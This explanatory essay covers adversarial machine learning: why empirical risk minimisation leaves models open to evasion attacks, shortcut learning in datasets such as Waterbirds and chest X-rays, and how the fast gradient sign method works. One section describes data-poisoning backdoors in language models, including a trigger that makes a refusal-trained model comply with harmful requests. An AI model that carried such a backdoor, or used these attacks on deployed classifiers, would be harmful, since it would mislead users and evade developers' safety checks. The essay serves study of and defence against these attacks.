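# Why supervised learning produces models that fail under attack

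## What does supervised learning optimise, and what does it leave out?

In supervised learning, people supply examples together with the right answers, and an algorithm fits a model to them. Spam filters, malware detectors and most programs that recognise objects in photographs are made this way. Such models are often right well over nine times in ten on ordinary inputs, but they fail far more often, and sometimes every time, when someone chooses the inputs to make them fail. Researchers have studied these failures since the early 2000s under the name of adversarial machine learning. One explanation is that training selects for whatever is right on average, so the model learns any pattern that happens to predict the answer, including some that stop predicting it under attack.

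### Fitting a classifier to examples

Supervised learning starts with a labelled dataset, a list of pairs (x, y) in which x is an input and y is its correct label. CIFAR-10, the usual test bed in this field, labels each of its small colour photographs with one of ten classes, such as "dog" or "ship". It has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a program receives each image as a row of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255.

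A classifier, written f, turns those numbers into a label. A neural network does this through a long series of simple arithmetic operations that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them, and it usually outputs a probability for each class. A loss function then measures how wrong the output is. The common choice for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

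Training is a search for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. The search almost always runs by gradient descent. The algorithm works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves all of them a little way in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of examples. (Minimising the number of mistakes directly would be more natural, but a tiny change in one parameter usually leaves that number exactly where it was, so there is no slope to follow.)

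A large enough network can memorise its training set, so developers hold back some examples and measure the share of them that the finished model gets right. This share is the standard accuracy. The held-out test is very reliable for what it measures. With 10,000 test images and a true error rate of 5%, the measured rate is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points.

The precision depends on where the test examples come from. Goodfellow (2019) explains in *A Research Agenda* that most machine learning assumes that examples are independent of one another and that training and test examples all come from the same data distribution. CIFAR-10 satisfies the second assumption because its makers picked the test images at random. An attacker has no reason to choose inputs that satisfy either assumption.

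### The standard risk and the adversarial risk

The quantity that the held-out test estimates, and that training tries to push down, is the standard risk:

E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

The E stands for expected value, which here is the classifier's average loss over all the examples that could be drawn from the data distribution.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside the average, which gives the adversarial risk:

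E[ max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

Examples are drawn as before. For each one, an opponent searches a fixed set of allowed changes, called the perturbation set, and applies the change δ that produces the highest loss. The formula averages these highest losses. The label y stays the same, on the assumption that no allowed change turns a dog into something else.

The opponent is normally allowed to leave the input unchanged, so the adversarial risk cannot be lower than the standard risk. A small adversarial risk therefore guarantees a small standard risk, but the reverse is not true. Suppose that only whole numbers occur as inputs, and that a classifier labels each of them correctly but mislabels every number 0.01 above a whole number. Its standard risk is zero, but an opponent who may add 0.01 can make it fail on every input.

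Real images resemble this toy case. The expectation weights each input by its probability, and nearly all possible rows of 3,072 numbers have almost zero probability, including most of those right beside a real photograph. Training does not penalise errors on these inputs, and they do not show up in the test. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that minimising risk hardly constrains the classifier's score in regions without data, and that a finite training set offers little evidence about what the score should be there. An unconstrained score can still be correct, and they noted that an attacker who enters such a region cannot count on success.

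### Waiting for an error and searching for one

If a filter errs on 1% of inputs, an attacker who submits independent random inputs needs 100 tries on average to find an error, and has an even chance of finding one by the 69th. If the filter is not updated and always gives the same answer to the same input, the attacker can then reuse the successful input indefinitely.

Goodfellow gives an example using CIFAR-10. Suppose an attacker can submit 10,000 images to a classifier with a 2% error rate. The attacker finds a misclassified image after about 50 tries and submits it again for the remaining 9,950, which raises the error rate to about 99.5%. Higher accuracy only delays the first mistake. To keep the error rate under this attack to 5%, the classifier would need to misclassify only about 1 in 10,000 ordinary images, and Goodfellow suspects that for many tasks not even an ideal classifier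 could do that.

An attacker who searches for errors can find them much faster than one who submits inputs at random. Mądry and colleagues tested a network that correctly read 99.2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection. They then altered each test digit in a single step computed from the network's gradients, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell to 6.4%. Finding an error in that network would take about 125 tries with random submission, but barely more than one with the computed step. Alterations of that size are visible, and the attacker had full access to the model, so these conditions favoured the attack.

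The damage depends on how a change is chosen as well as on its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared random noise with changes found by optimisation on smaller MNIST networks. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 left the error rate at 2.2%, almost the same as on clean digits. Optimised changes of about the same size raised it to 100%. Even when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly. A developer who tested this kind of network by adding noise would have concluded that it was robust.

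Specialists disagree about how much the ordinary error rate matters to security, in one case within a single paper. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "test set attack" for submitting unaltered inputs until the model misclassifies one. It observes that many proposed defences raise the error rate on ordinary inputs and so make this attack easier. More generally, it holds that a classifier that errs over a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate section. He thinks the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant, and that security depends on how easily an attacker can find errors, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The one-step attack supports his view, because it directly computes a single point, which has no volume, and the model usually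 misclassifies that point.

### What the attacker may change

Attacks on classifiers fall into two broad kinds, according to when they happen. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), separates a training stage, in which an algorithm fits the model to labelled data, from a deployment stage, in which the finished model makes predictions on new inputs. In evasion, which happens at deployment, the attacker changes the model's input but not the model. An input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong is an adversarial example. In poisoning, which happens during training, the attacker inserts or modifies training data, so empirical risk minimisation may work perfectly but on the wrong examples. The adversarial risk above describes evasion only.

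It also depends entirely on the perturbation set. For images, the set usually lets every value move up or down by at most a fixed amount, ε. On CIFAR-10 the customary limit is ε = 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 values may shift by at most 8 steps on its scale of 255, about 3% of the range. The share of test images that a model still gets right under every such change is its robust accuracy. Nobody can try all the changes, so researchers run strong attacks and report the share of images the model still classifies correctly. The published figure can therefore be too high but not too low. The last row of RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by robust accuracy, is an ordinarily trained network with a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

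Few real attackers work under such a rule. Gilmer and colleagues found no real case in which an attacker needed changes that nobody could notice. They give the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past an automatic copyright detector. Viewers will put up with cropping and borders, so the changes can be obvious. The ε rule is also a poor measure of what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to spot, yet for most images it counts as a large change. Goodfellow adds that the adversarial risk is not a true worst case, because the attacker chooses the alteration but the image is still drawn at random.

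These objections limit what a good score on the ε test can show about security, but they matter much less when the score is bad. A classifier that mislabels every image after changes of 3% has not learned to recognise dogs and ships the way people do, whether or not a real attacker would use such small changes.

### From spam filters to image networks

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on attacks against machine learning to work on spam filters around 2004, a decade before the work on deep networks that many papers treat as its beginning.

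*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) observes that nearly all data mining algorithms assume the data miner's actions don't affect the source of the data. Spammers break that assumption because they rewrite their messages in response to the filter. The paper treats filtering as a game in which both sides can lose points. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as though words occurred independently. The spammer knew everything about the filter, gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost one point for each word added, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. The test messages came from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when the spammer didn't adapt, and all 481 when the spammer added the words most typical of legitimate mail. When the spammer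 replaced words with synonyms instead, the filter missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that took the spammer's best strategy into account, and against the added words it missed only 93 spam messages. This is an early sign that modelling the opponent can help, although this filter was built with exact knowledge of what the spammer would do. When the filter and the spammer adapted to each other over many rounds, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek soon dropped the assumption that the spammer knows everything. They gave efficient methods for learning enough about a simple filter to get past it.

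Those filters were linear, meaning they added up weighted evidence. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues showed how to attack more flexible models too, including neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that try to keep a wide gap between the classes). Their method also uses gradient descent, but applies it to the input instead of the parameters. The attacker adjusts the features of a malicious file step by step to lower its "malicious" score, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They tested the attack on detectors of malware in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, and found the detectors easy to evade.

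Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in image recognition and coined the term "adversarial example" for it. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They found one for every network they studied and every image they tried, and it was usually very hard to see. This surprised researchers, who had assumed that a network that generalises well to new photographs would at least be reliable on images very close to the old ones.

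They also split the MNIST training set into two halves with no images in common and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples made for one network raised the error of a network of the same design, trained on the other half, to 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes by about 40% on average, the second network's error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. The errors are therefore not just due to the particular images in one training sample. But both networks were trained on the same kind of data by the same procedure, so the experiment doesn't show whether the data or the procedure caused their shared weakness.

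### Data, optimiser and missing objective

People who blame supervised learning for this fragility make one or more of three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One possible cause of failure under attack is the training data. Some patterns in the data match the label by accident or because somebody planted them. Others, called non-robust features, do predict the label, but a small change to the input can reverse them. Training picks up such patterns because using them lowers the average loss. If this is the main cause, cleaner or richer data should help, and different models trained on the same data should fail on the same inputs.

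Another possible explanation is that the optimiser favours fragile solutions. A large network can fit its training set in a vast number of ways, and the boundary between classes may lie well away from the examples or very close to them. Gradient descent reaches only some of these solutions, and it may favour the fragile ones. If so, a different algorithm should find a more robust classifier from the same examples and the same loss.

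The standard risk has no term for the loss at a perturbed input x + δ, so training does not directly reduce that loss. The obvious remedy is to minimise the adversarial risk, as adversarial training attempts to do. The missing term explains why standard training does not guarantee robustness, but not why robust accuracy is 0.0% rather than 40% or 60%. Something in the data, the optimiser or the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions must also place errors very close to almost every image.

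## How do accidental or planted patterns in the training data end up in the model?

Training data often contain patterns that correlate with the label but have nothing to do with what it means. These patterns are called spurious correlations, and a decision rule that a model learns from one is called a shortcut. A model can learn a shortcut even when nobody has made a mistake and the algorithm works perfectly, because the shortcut may be the best available solution to the problem the developer set.

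### Cows, camels and backgrounds

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells cows from camels and collects photographs, half of each. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so the background matches the animal in 95% of the photographs. The animal's shape is a cue as well, but some animals are far away or half hidden, and reading the shape gives the right answer only 90% of the time. If the two cues err independently, the photographs divide like this:

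| Background cue | Shape cue | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% |
| right | wrong | 9.5% |
| wrong | right | 4.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% |

The cues disagree in 14% of the photographs, and in those the background is right about twice as often as the shape. The most accurate rule therefore always follows the background. This rule scores 95%, while following the shape scores 90%, so a developer who compares the two on held-out photographs will choose the background rule. If someone then swaps every background, putting the cows on sand and the camels on grass, the background rule scores 0% while the shape rule still scores 90%.

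Training usually minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of mistakes, but this changes little. A model that combines both cues into a probability has the lowest average loss, about 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the background alone and 0.33 for the shape alone. When the cues conflict, the combined model gives the background's answer a probability of 68%, so it too gets every photograph wrong after the swap. Its average loss rises to 1.54, more than twice that of a coin toss. Even if the shape were right 97% of the time, using the background as well would still lower the loss. The background would stop helping only if the shape were a perfect cue, and even then gradient descent might produce a model that relies on the background if that cue is simpler to learn.

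The loss depends on how often inputs and labels occur together, not on why they do. Both the animal's shape and the grass under it occur with the label "cow". People know from outside the dataset that a cow on a beach is still a cow. A million more photographs from the same source would not help, because the background would still match the label in 95% of them.

### Waterbirds on land

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created almost the same situation with real photographs. They cut out birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appeared against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appeared against a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

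This benchmark, called Waterbirds, has four groups of images, one for each pairing of bird and background. A network trained in the standard way classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but its accuracy in the group where it did worst, called the worst-group accuracy, was only 60.0%. A network that used only the background would have scored close to zero in that group, so this one had also learned something about birds. It had fitted nearly every training image, including the exceptions, so little training loss remained to push it towards a better rule.

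The same researchers trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs from a dataset called CelebA. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The network's average accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy on the group where it did worst was 41.1%, which is worse than guessing.

In security terms, worst-group accuracy is the accuracy that remains when an attacker can choose the combination of subject and background but cannot otherwise alter the picture. Even an attacker this weak cuts accuracy on Waterbirds by 37 percentage points.

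### X-rays that give away the hospital

Waterbirds is artificial, but the same problem has arisen unplanned in hospital data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The share that showed signs of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a network of hospitals in Indiana.

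They scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A pneumonia network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Another network correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Ranking patients only by their hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where location can't help, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

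Being able to recognise the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia network used it, so Zech and colleagues ran a more direct test. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. All they changed was how the cases were split between the hospitals. With a rate of 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 on the home hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The spurious correlation made the model look much better and probably made it worse. (The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be chance.)

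One clue to which hospital an X-ray came from was a small metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because other parts of the image also identified it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Two years later, the first COVID-19 detectors had the same problem in a more extreme form. Developers often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.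 They also built a second dataset from a single region of Spain, which they expected to be cleaner. Networks trained on either dataset scored above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other, losing about half of their advantage over guessing.

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This shifted the predictions towards the diagnosis that usually came with each marker, and shifted them more than swapping random patches of the same size. Someone who wanted a false result could make the same edit.

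Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut either. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and position in X-rays from new hospitals, so a model that relies on these may score well there without using signs of disease. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that such COVID-19 detectors were probably used rarely or never in clinical practice.

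### The habits of annotators

People who write examples for text datasets can introduce spurious correlations. In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, developers showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write one new sentence for each of the three labels.

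Crowd workers who write many such sentences develop habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that contradictions often contained words like "nobody" and "never". When workers had to write a sentence that followed from the original, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the original sentences described pictures of dogs. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, which included an example where a sentence about two dogs running became one about animals outdoors.

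The researchers then trained a simple classifier that never saw the first sentence. The question makes no sense without that sentence, but the classifier still chose the right label in 67% of SNLI cases and 53% of MultiNLI cases. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%. They also tested three leading models of the time separately on the examples this classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best model scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, since some examples in the second set may simply be harder, but the model's overall score of 86.5% clearly overstated how well it understood the sentences.

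A correlation in the dataset does not have to end up in the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) introduced an automatic way to check whether it has. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a certain word, and writes a short program to detect each one in a sentence. The system keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, edits them out of sentences without changing the meaning, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes. Of ten patterns in MultiNLI, the language model BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same examples. When the task was to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, the method found no pattern that the model relied on. The dataset therefore determines which patterns are available, but something else about the model affects which ones it relies on.

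### Do large pretrained models still take shortcuts?

Most of these experiments used fairly small networks and datasets that are narrow by current standards. Newer models train on billions of images or trillions of words. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 only partly support the hope that this much variety averages out accidental patterns.

Vision-language models learn from images and their captions, and can then classify a picture by finding the description that fits it best. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 of these models, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, UrbanCars, the models had to tell whether a car was a city type or a country type when the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, could suggest the wrong answer. Larger models were better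 at recognising ordinary objects, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy (1 would be a perfect match). But the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, meaning accuracy on the group of pictures a model gets wrong most often, was 0.05, or practically zero. Three models with ordinary accuracy between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

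The researchers also compared pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model scored on average 4.2 points lower on the worst group, but it did better in about half of the pairs, so this does not show that size does harm. The training data mattered more. The correlation between the amount of data and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.41, and models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to the filtering alone, but the two averages cover different sets of models, so some of the gap may have other causes.

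Larger language models were not more robust in a 2025 experiment either. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital, always came in its own sentence pattern. Afterwards, the 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another topic. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 93% and 42%. Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference if the familiar pattern was kept. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

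This shows that such models can pick up a very strong shortcut in the training data, but not how often they do so in practice. Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested finished models on tasks from a common instruction dataset. One OLMo-2 model's score for judging the sentiment of short messages fell from 85% to 48% when the sentence pattern came from another task, and GPT-4o's results were similar. The evidence for Llama 4 Maverick was weaker, with its score on a sentence-inference task falling only from 84% to 81%.

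A person looking through the data would probably never notice some of the shortcuts in it. Cameras and image-processing software leave faint traces in the pixels, and different subjects tend to come with different traces. In web photographs, for example, football is usually photographed at longer focal lengths than plots of land are. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) deliberately strengthened the link between subject and trace. They assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each class of object in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and varied how many of the training photographs followed the assignment. As the link grew stronger, the network's accuracy fell on the original test photographs and rose on test photographs with the same link, as the cow and camel calculation would predict.

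The natural link between compression and subject in ImageNet is much weaker, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the effect in practice is presumably smaller. Stojnić and colleagues found stronger links between camera settings and subject in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. They trained networks on three equally large LAION subsets. The weaker the link in a subset, the better the network trained on it recognised objects.

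Medicine now has foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and reuse for many diagnoses. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds one disease to a real chest X-ray and leaves the rest of the image mostly unchanged. In every model tested, adding one disease also changed the predictions for all the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia. The editing itself may explain some of this, because both foundation models tended to predict fluid in the edited images whatever disease the tool had added, which suggests that they were reacting partly to traces of the tool.

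Like the hospital detector, foundation models for tissue samples can pick up where a sample came from. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 such models on samples from 34 medical centres. Several grouped the samples more by centre than by biology. According to the review, a model can contain information about the centre without relying on it. But when the testers deliberately linked centre and diagnosis, as Zech and colleagues had done, errors were more common where the technical cues were easier to access.

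### Patterns that an attacker plants

An attacker who can add to the training data can create a spurious correlation on purpose. In a backdoor attack, which is a kind of poisoning, the attacker inserts examples that always pair a rare signal, the trigger, with the output the attacker wants. The trigger may be an unusual phrase in a text or a small mark in an image. For example, the attacker might add a few cows with a yellow square in the corner and the label "camel" to the cow and camel dataset. The square then predicts "camel" every time, which makes it more reliable than the background or the shape. Empirical risk minimisation cannot treat the square differently from a genuine cue.

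Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor, because no test photograph contains the yellow square. The model can have the same standard accuracy as a clean one and still call every cow with the square a camel. This makes a planted pattern harder to find than an accidental one. A developer who thinks to check for the accidental pattern can measure accuracy on the 5% of photographs with the wrong background, but the dataset contains no such exceptions for the backdoor.

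In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a language model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. This held for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, across 72 models trained from scratch. Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large language models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

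The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training text, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well.

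This is probably because clean text doesn't contradict the backdoor. A photograph of a cow on sand counts against the rule "sand means camel", but a document without the trigger phrase gives no evidence about what should follow it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would help offset any dilution.

The same pattern held for two other kinds of backdoor, whose success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. One made a model switch from English to German. The other made a model that was learning to refuse harmful requests comply when the trigger was present. This second model still refused without the trigger, and usually also when a similar phrase replaced it, so a tester who did not know the exact trigger would probably have missed the backdoor. Further training on clean text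 slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

These experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and most of the behaviours tested were simple and easy to measure, so the figure of 250 may not hold for much larger models or subtler behaviours. But the old argument that large models are safe because they are trained on so much data is now much weaker.

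### How far better data helps

One objection is that these problems come from bad datasets, and that developers should collect better ones. This is right in the cow and camel case. Among 1,000 photographs, 950 have the expected background and 50 don't. If the developer counts each of the 50 exceptions 19 times, the two sets have equal weight and the background no longer predicts the animal. The best rule is then to follow the shape, which scores 90% with any background. On ordinary photographs, this is five points less accurate than following the background, because the background is useful there.

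Sagawa and colleagues tried this reweighting on real data, together with a stricter method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). Group DRO does not minimise the average loss over all examples but the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

max over groups g of E[ loss(f(x), y) in group g ]

As in the adversarial risk, an opponent chooses the worst case for the model, but here the opponent picks a group and cannot change individual inputs. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The figures for ordinary training differ slightly from those above because the researchers tuned all three methods for this comparison.

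| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

The gains on the two image datasets were very large, though average accuracy fell by two to four points. On the sentence pairs, reweighting made results slightly worse and only group DRO helped. Large networks can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves group DRO with no worst group to improve. With standard settings, group DRO left the worst-group accuracy on CelebA unchanged at 41.1%. It worked once the researchers stopped training early or penalised large parameters.

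Both methods need to know which group each training example belongs to, so somebody has to suspect the shortcut in advance and label the data for it. Imperfect labels can still help. On CelebA, the researchers replaced the label for sex with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO still reached 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same settings.

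Automatic discovery can remove some of this work. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns their system found as groups for retraining. On a dataset of toxic online comments, they matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of a method that needs people to label which demographic groups each comment mentions. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat common shortcuts, accuracy rose by up to 12.58 points. But such a system can find only patterns that the language model proposes, and the faint traces a camera leaves in the pixels would be hard to put into words.

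Even correctly defined groups protect a model only against the change they describe. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the minority groups themselves between training and testing, for instance by altering the mix of bird species. Most existing remedies then lost accuracy in the worst group, one by about 34.7%.

Collecting balanced data from the start also works when the developer knows what to balance. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, equalizing pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals almost closed the gap between the network's performance there and its performance elsewhere. But discarding data to achieve balance can hurt performance. Their network scored 0.815 in Indiana when trained on the full, unbalanced collection and 0.732 when trained on 20,000 balanced patients. Both figures have wide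 uncertainty, but the smaller, balanced dataset was not an obvious improvement for patients in Indiana.

Having experts curate the data seems to help too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used specialised networks to search COVID-19 X-ray collections for particular shortcuts. It found that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in a collection assembled by computer scientists, but found no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that the networks were not looking for.

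Deleting the suspicious examples is less promising. Gururangan and colleagues note that if a developer removes every contradiction containing the word "no", the word remains mostly in sentences with the other two labels and becomes a new clue. And if the shortcut and the label coincide perfectly, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, there are no exceptions to give more weight to. Joseph Janizek, a researcher on that study, told the Allen School that the usual techniques don't work in this case. The developer has to collect different data instead.

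Some methods require less foresight because they change the images instead of sorting them. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly altering colours, blurring images and converting them to greyscale during training made networks much less sensitive to camera and processing traces. Measures aimed only at JPEG compression also reduced sensitivity to other traces. In chest X-rays, adding artificially edited images to the training set removed the models' reliance on unrelated diseases, according to *RoentMod*. With both approaches, the developer must still decide which changes should not affect the answer.

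That requirement is much harder to meet against a planted backdoor. Reweighting needs the examples with the trigger, and balanced collection needs examples in which the trigger appears with the correct label. A developer who could identify either would already have found the attack. Adding clean data is the only remedy that does not need this knowledge, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues it made little difference during the original training and worked only slowly afterwards.

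## Why can a change too small to notice alter the prediction?

Shortcuts explain why a model can fail when the background of a photograph changes, but not why it can fail when a person sees no change. One explanation is that a network adds up thousands of tiny effects, and an attacker can make nearly all of them shift the prediction in the same direction. Another is that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every point can lie close to a boundary between classes.

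### How thousands of tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. Suppose an attacker who wants a higher score may move every input value by at most ε. The best plan is to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε. All the changes then push the score upwards, by a total of

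ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, rescaled here to run from 0 to 1. In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction that raises the score, each shift adds only about 0.0003, but together they add about 0.96. If the attacker picks each direction at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.017. Both changes alter every value by the same amount, but the aligned one is √3,072, or about 55, times as effective.

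This explains why random noise did so little damage in the experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, while optimised changes of about the same size did a great deal. It also explains why training with noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise added, and an attack still made it misclassify 86.2% of digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

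The advantage of an aligned change over a random one grows with the size of the input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values), the aligned change is about 388 times as effective. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that the shift an aligned change produces grows in proportion to the number of values, n, while no single value changes by more than ε. That assumes the weights stay the same size on average. A model with more inputs can use smaller weights, and then the shift grows more slowly or not at all.

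Whether a shift of 0.96 matters depends on how far apart the scores of the two classes are. Suppose all the weights are +0.01, so that the score measures total brightness, and the task is to separate dark images from images that are brighter by half the scale. The typical scores of the two classes then differ by about 15, and a shift of 0.96 is harmless. So a linear model is not automatically fragile. It becomes fragile when its accuracy comes from adding up many weak cues, each of which the attacker can cancel or reverse. (Whether such cues are errors or real patterns in the data is a separate question.)

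### The fast gradient sign step

A neural network as a whole is not a weighted sum, but developers build most networks from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as linear in the neighbourhood of a given image. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of 3,072 numbers that show how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. For a small change δ,

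loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This is a weighted sum again, with g in place of the weights. The attacker raises the loss most by moving each value by ε in the direction of its gradient:

δ = ε × sign(g)

The sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The researchers named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient computation, like those that training performs for the parameters. Mądry and colleagues used it as the one-step attack on their digit network.

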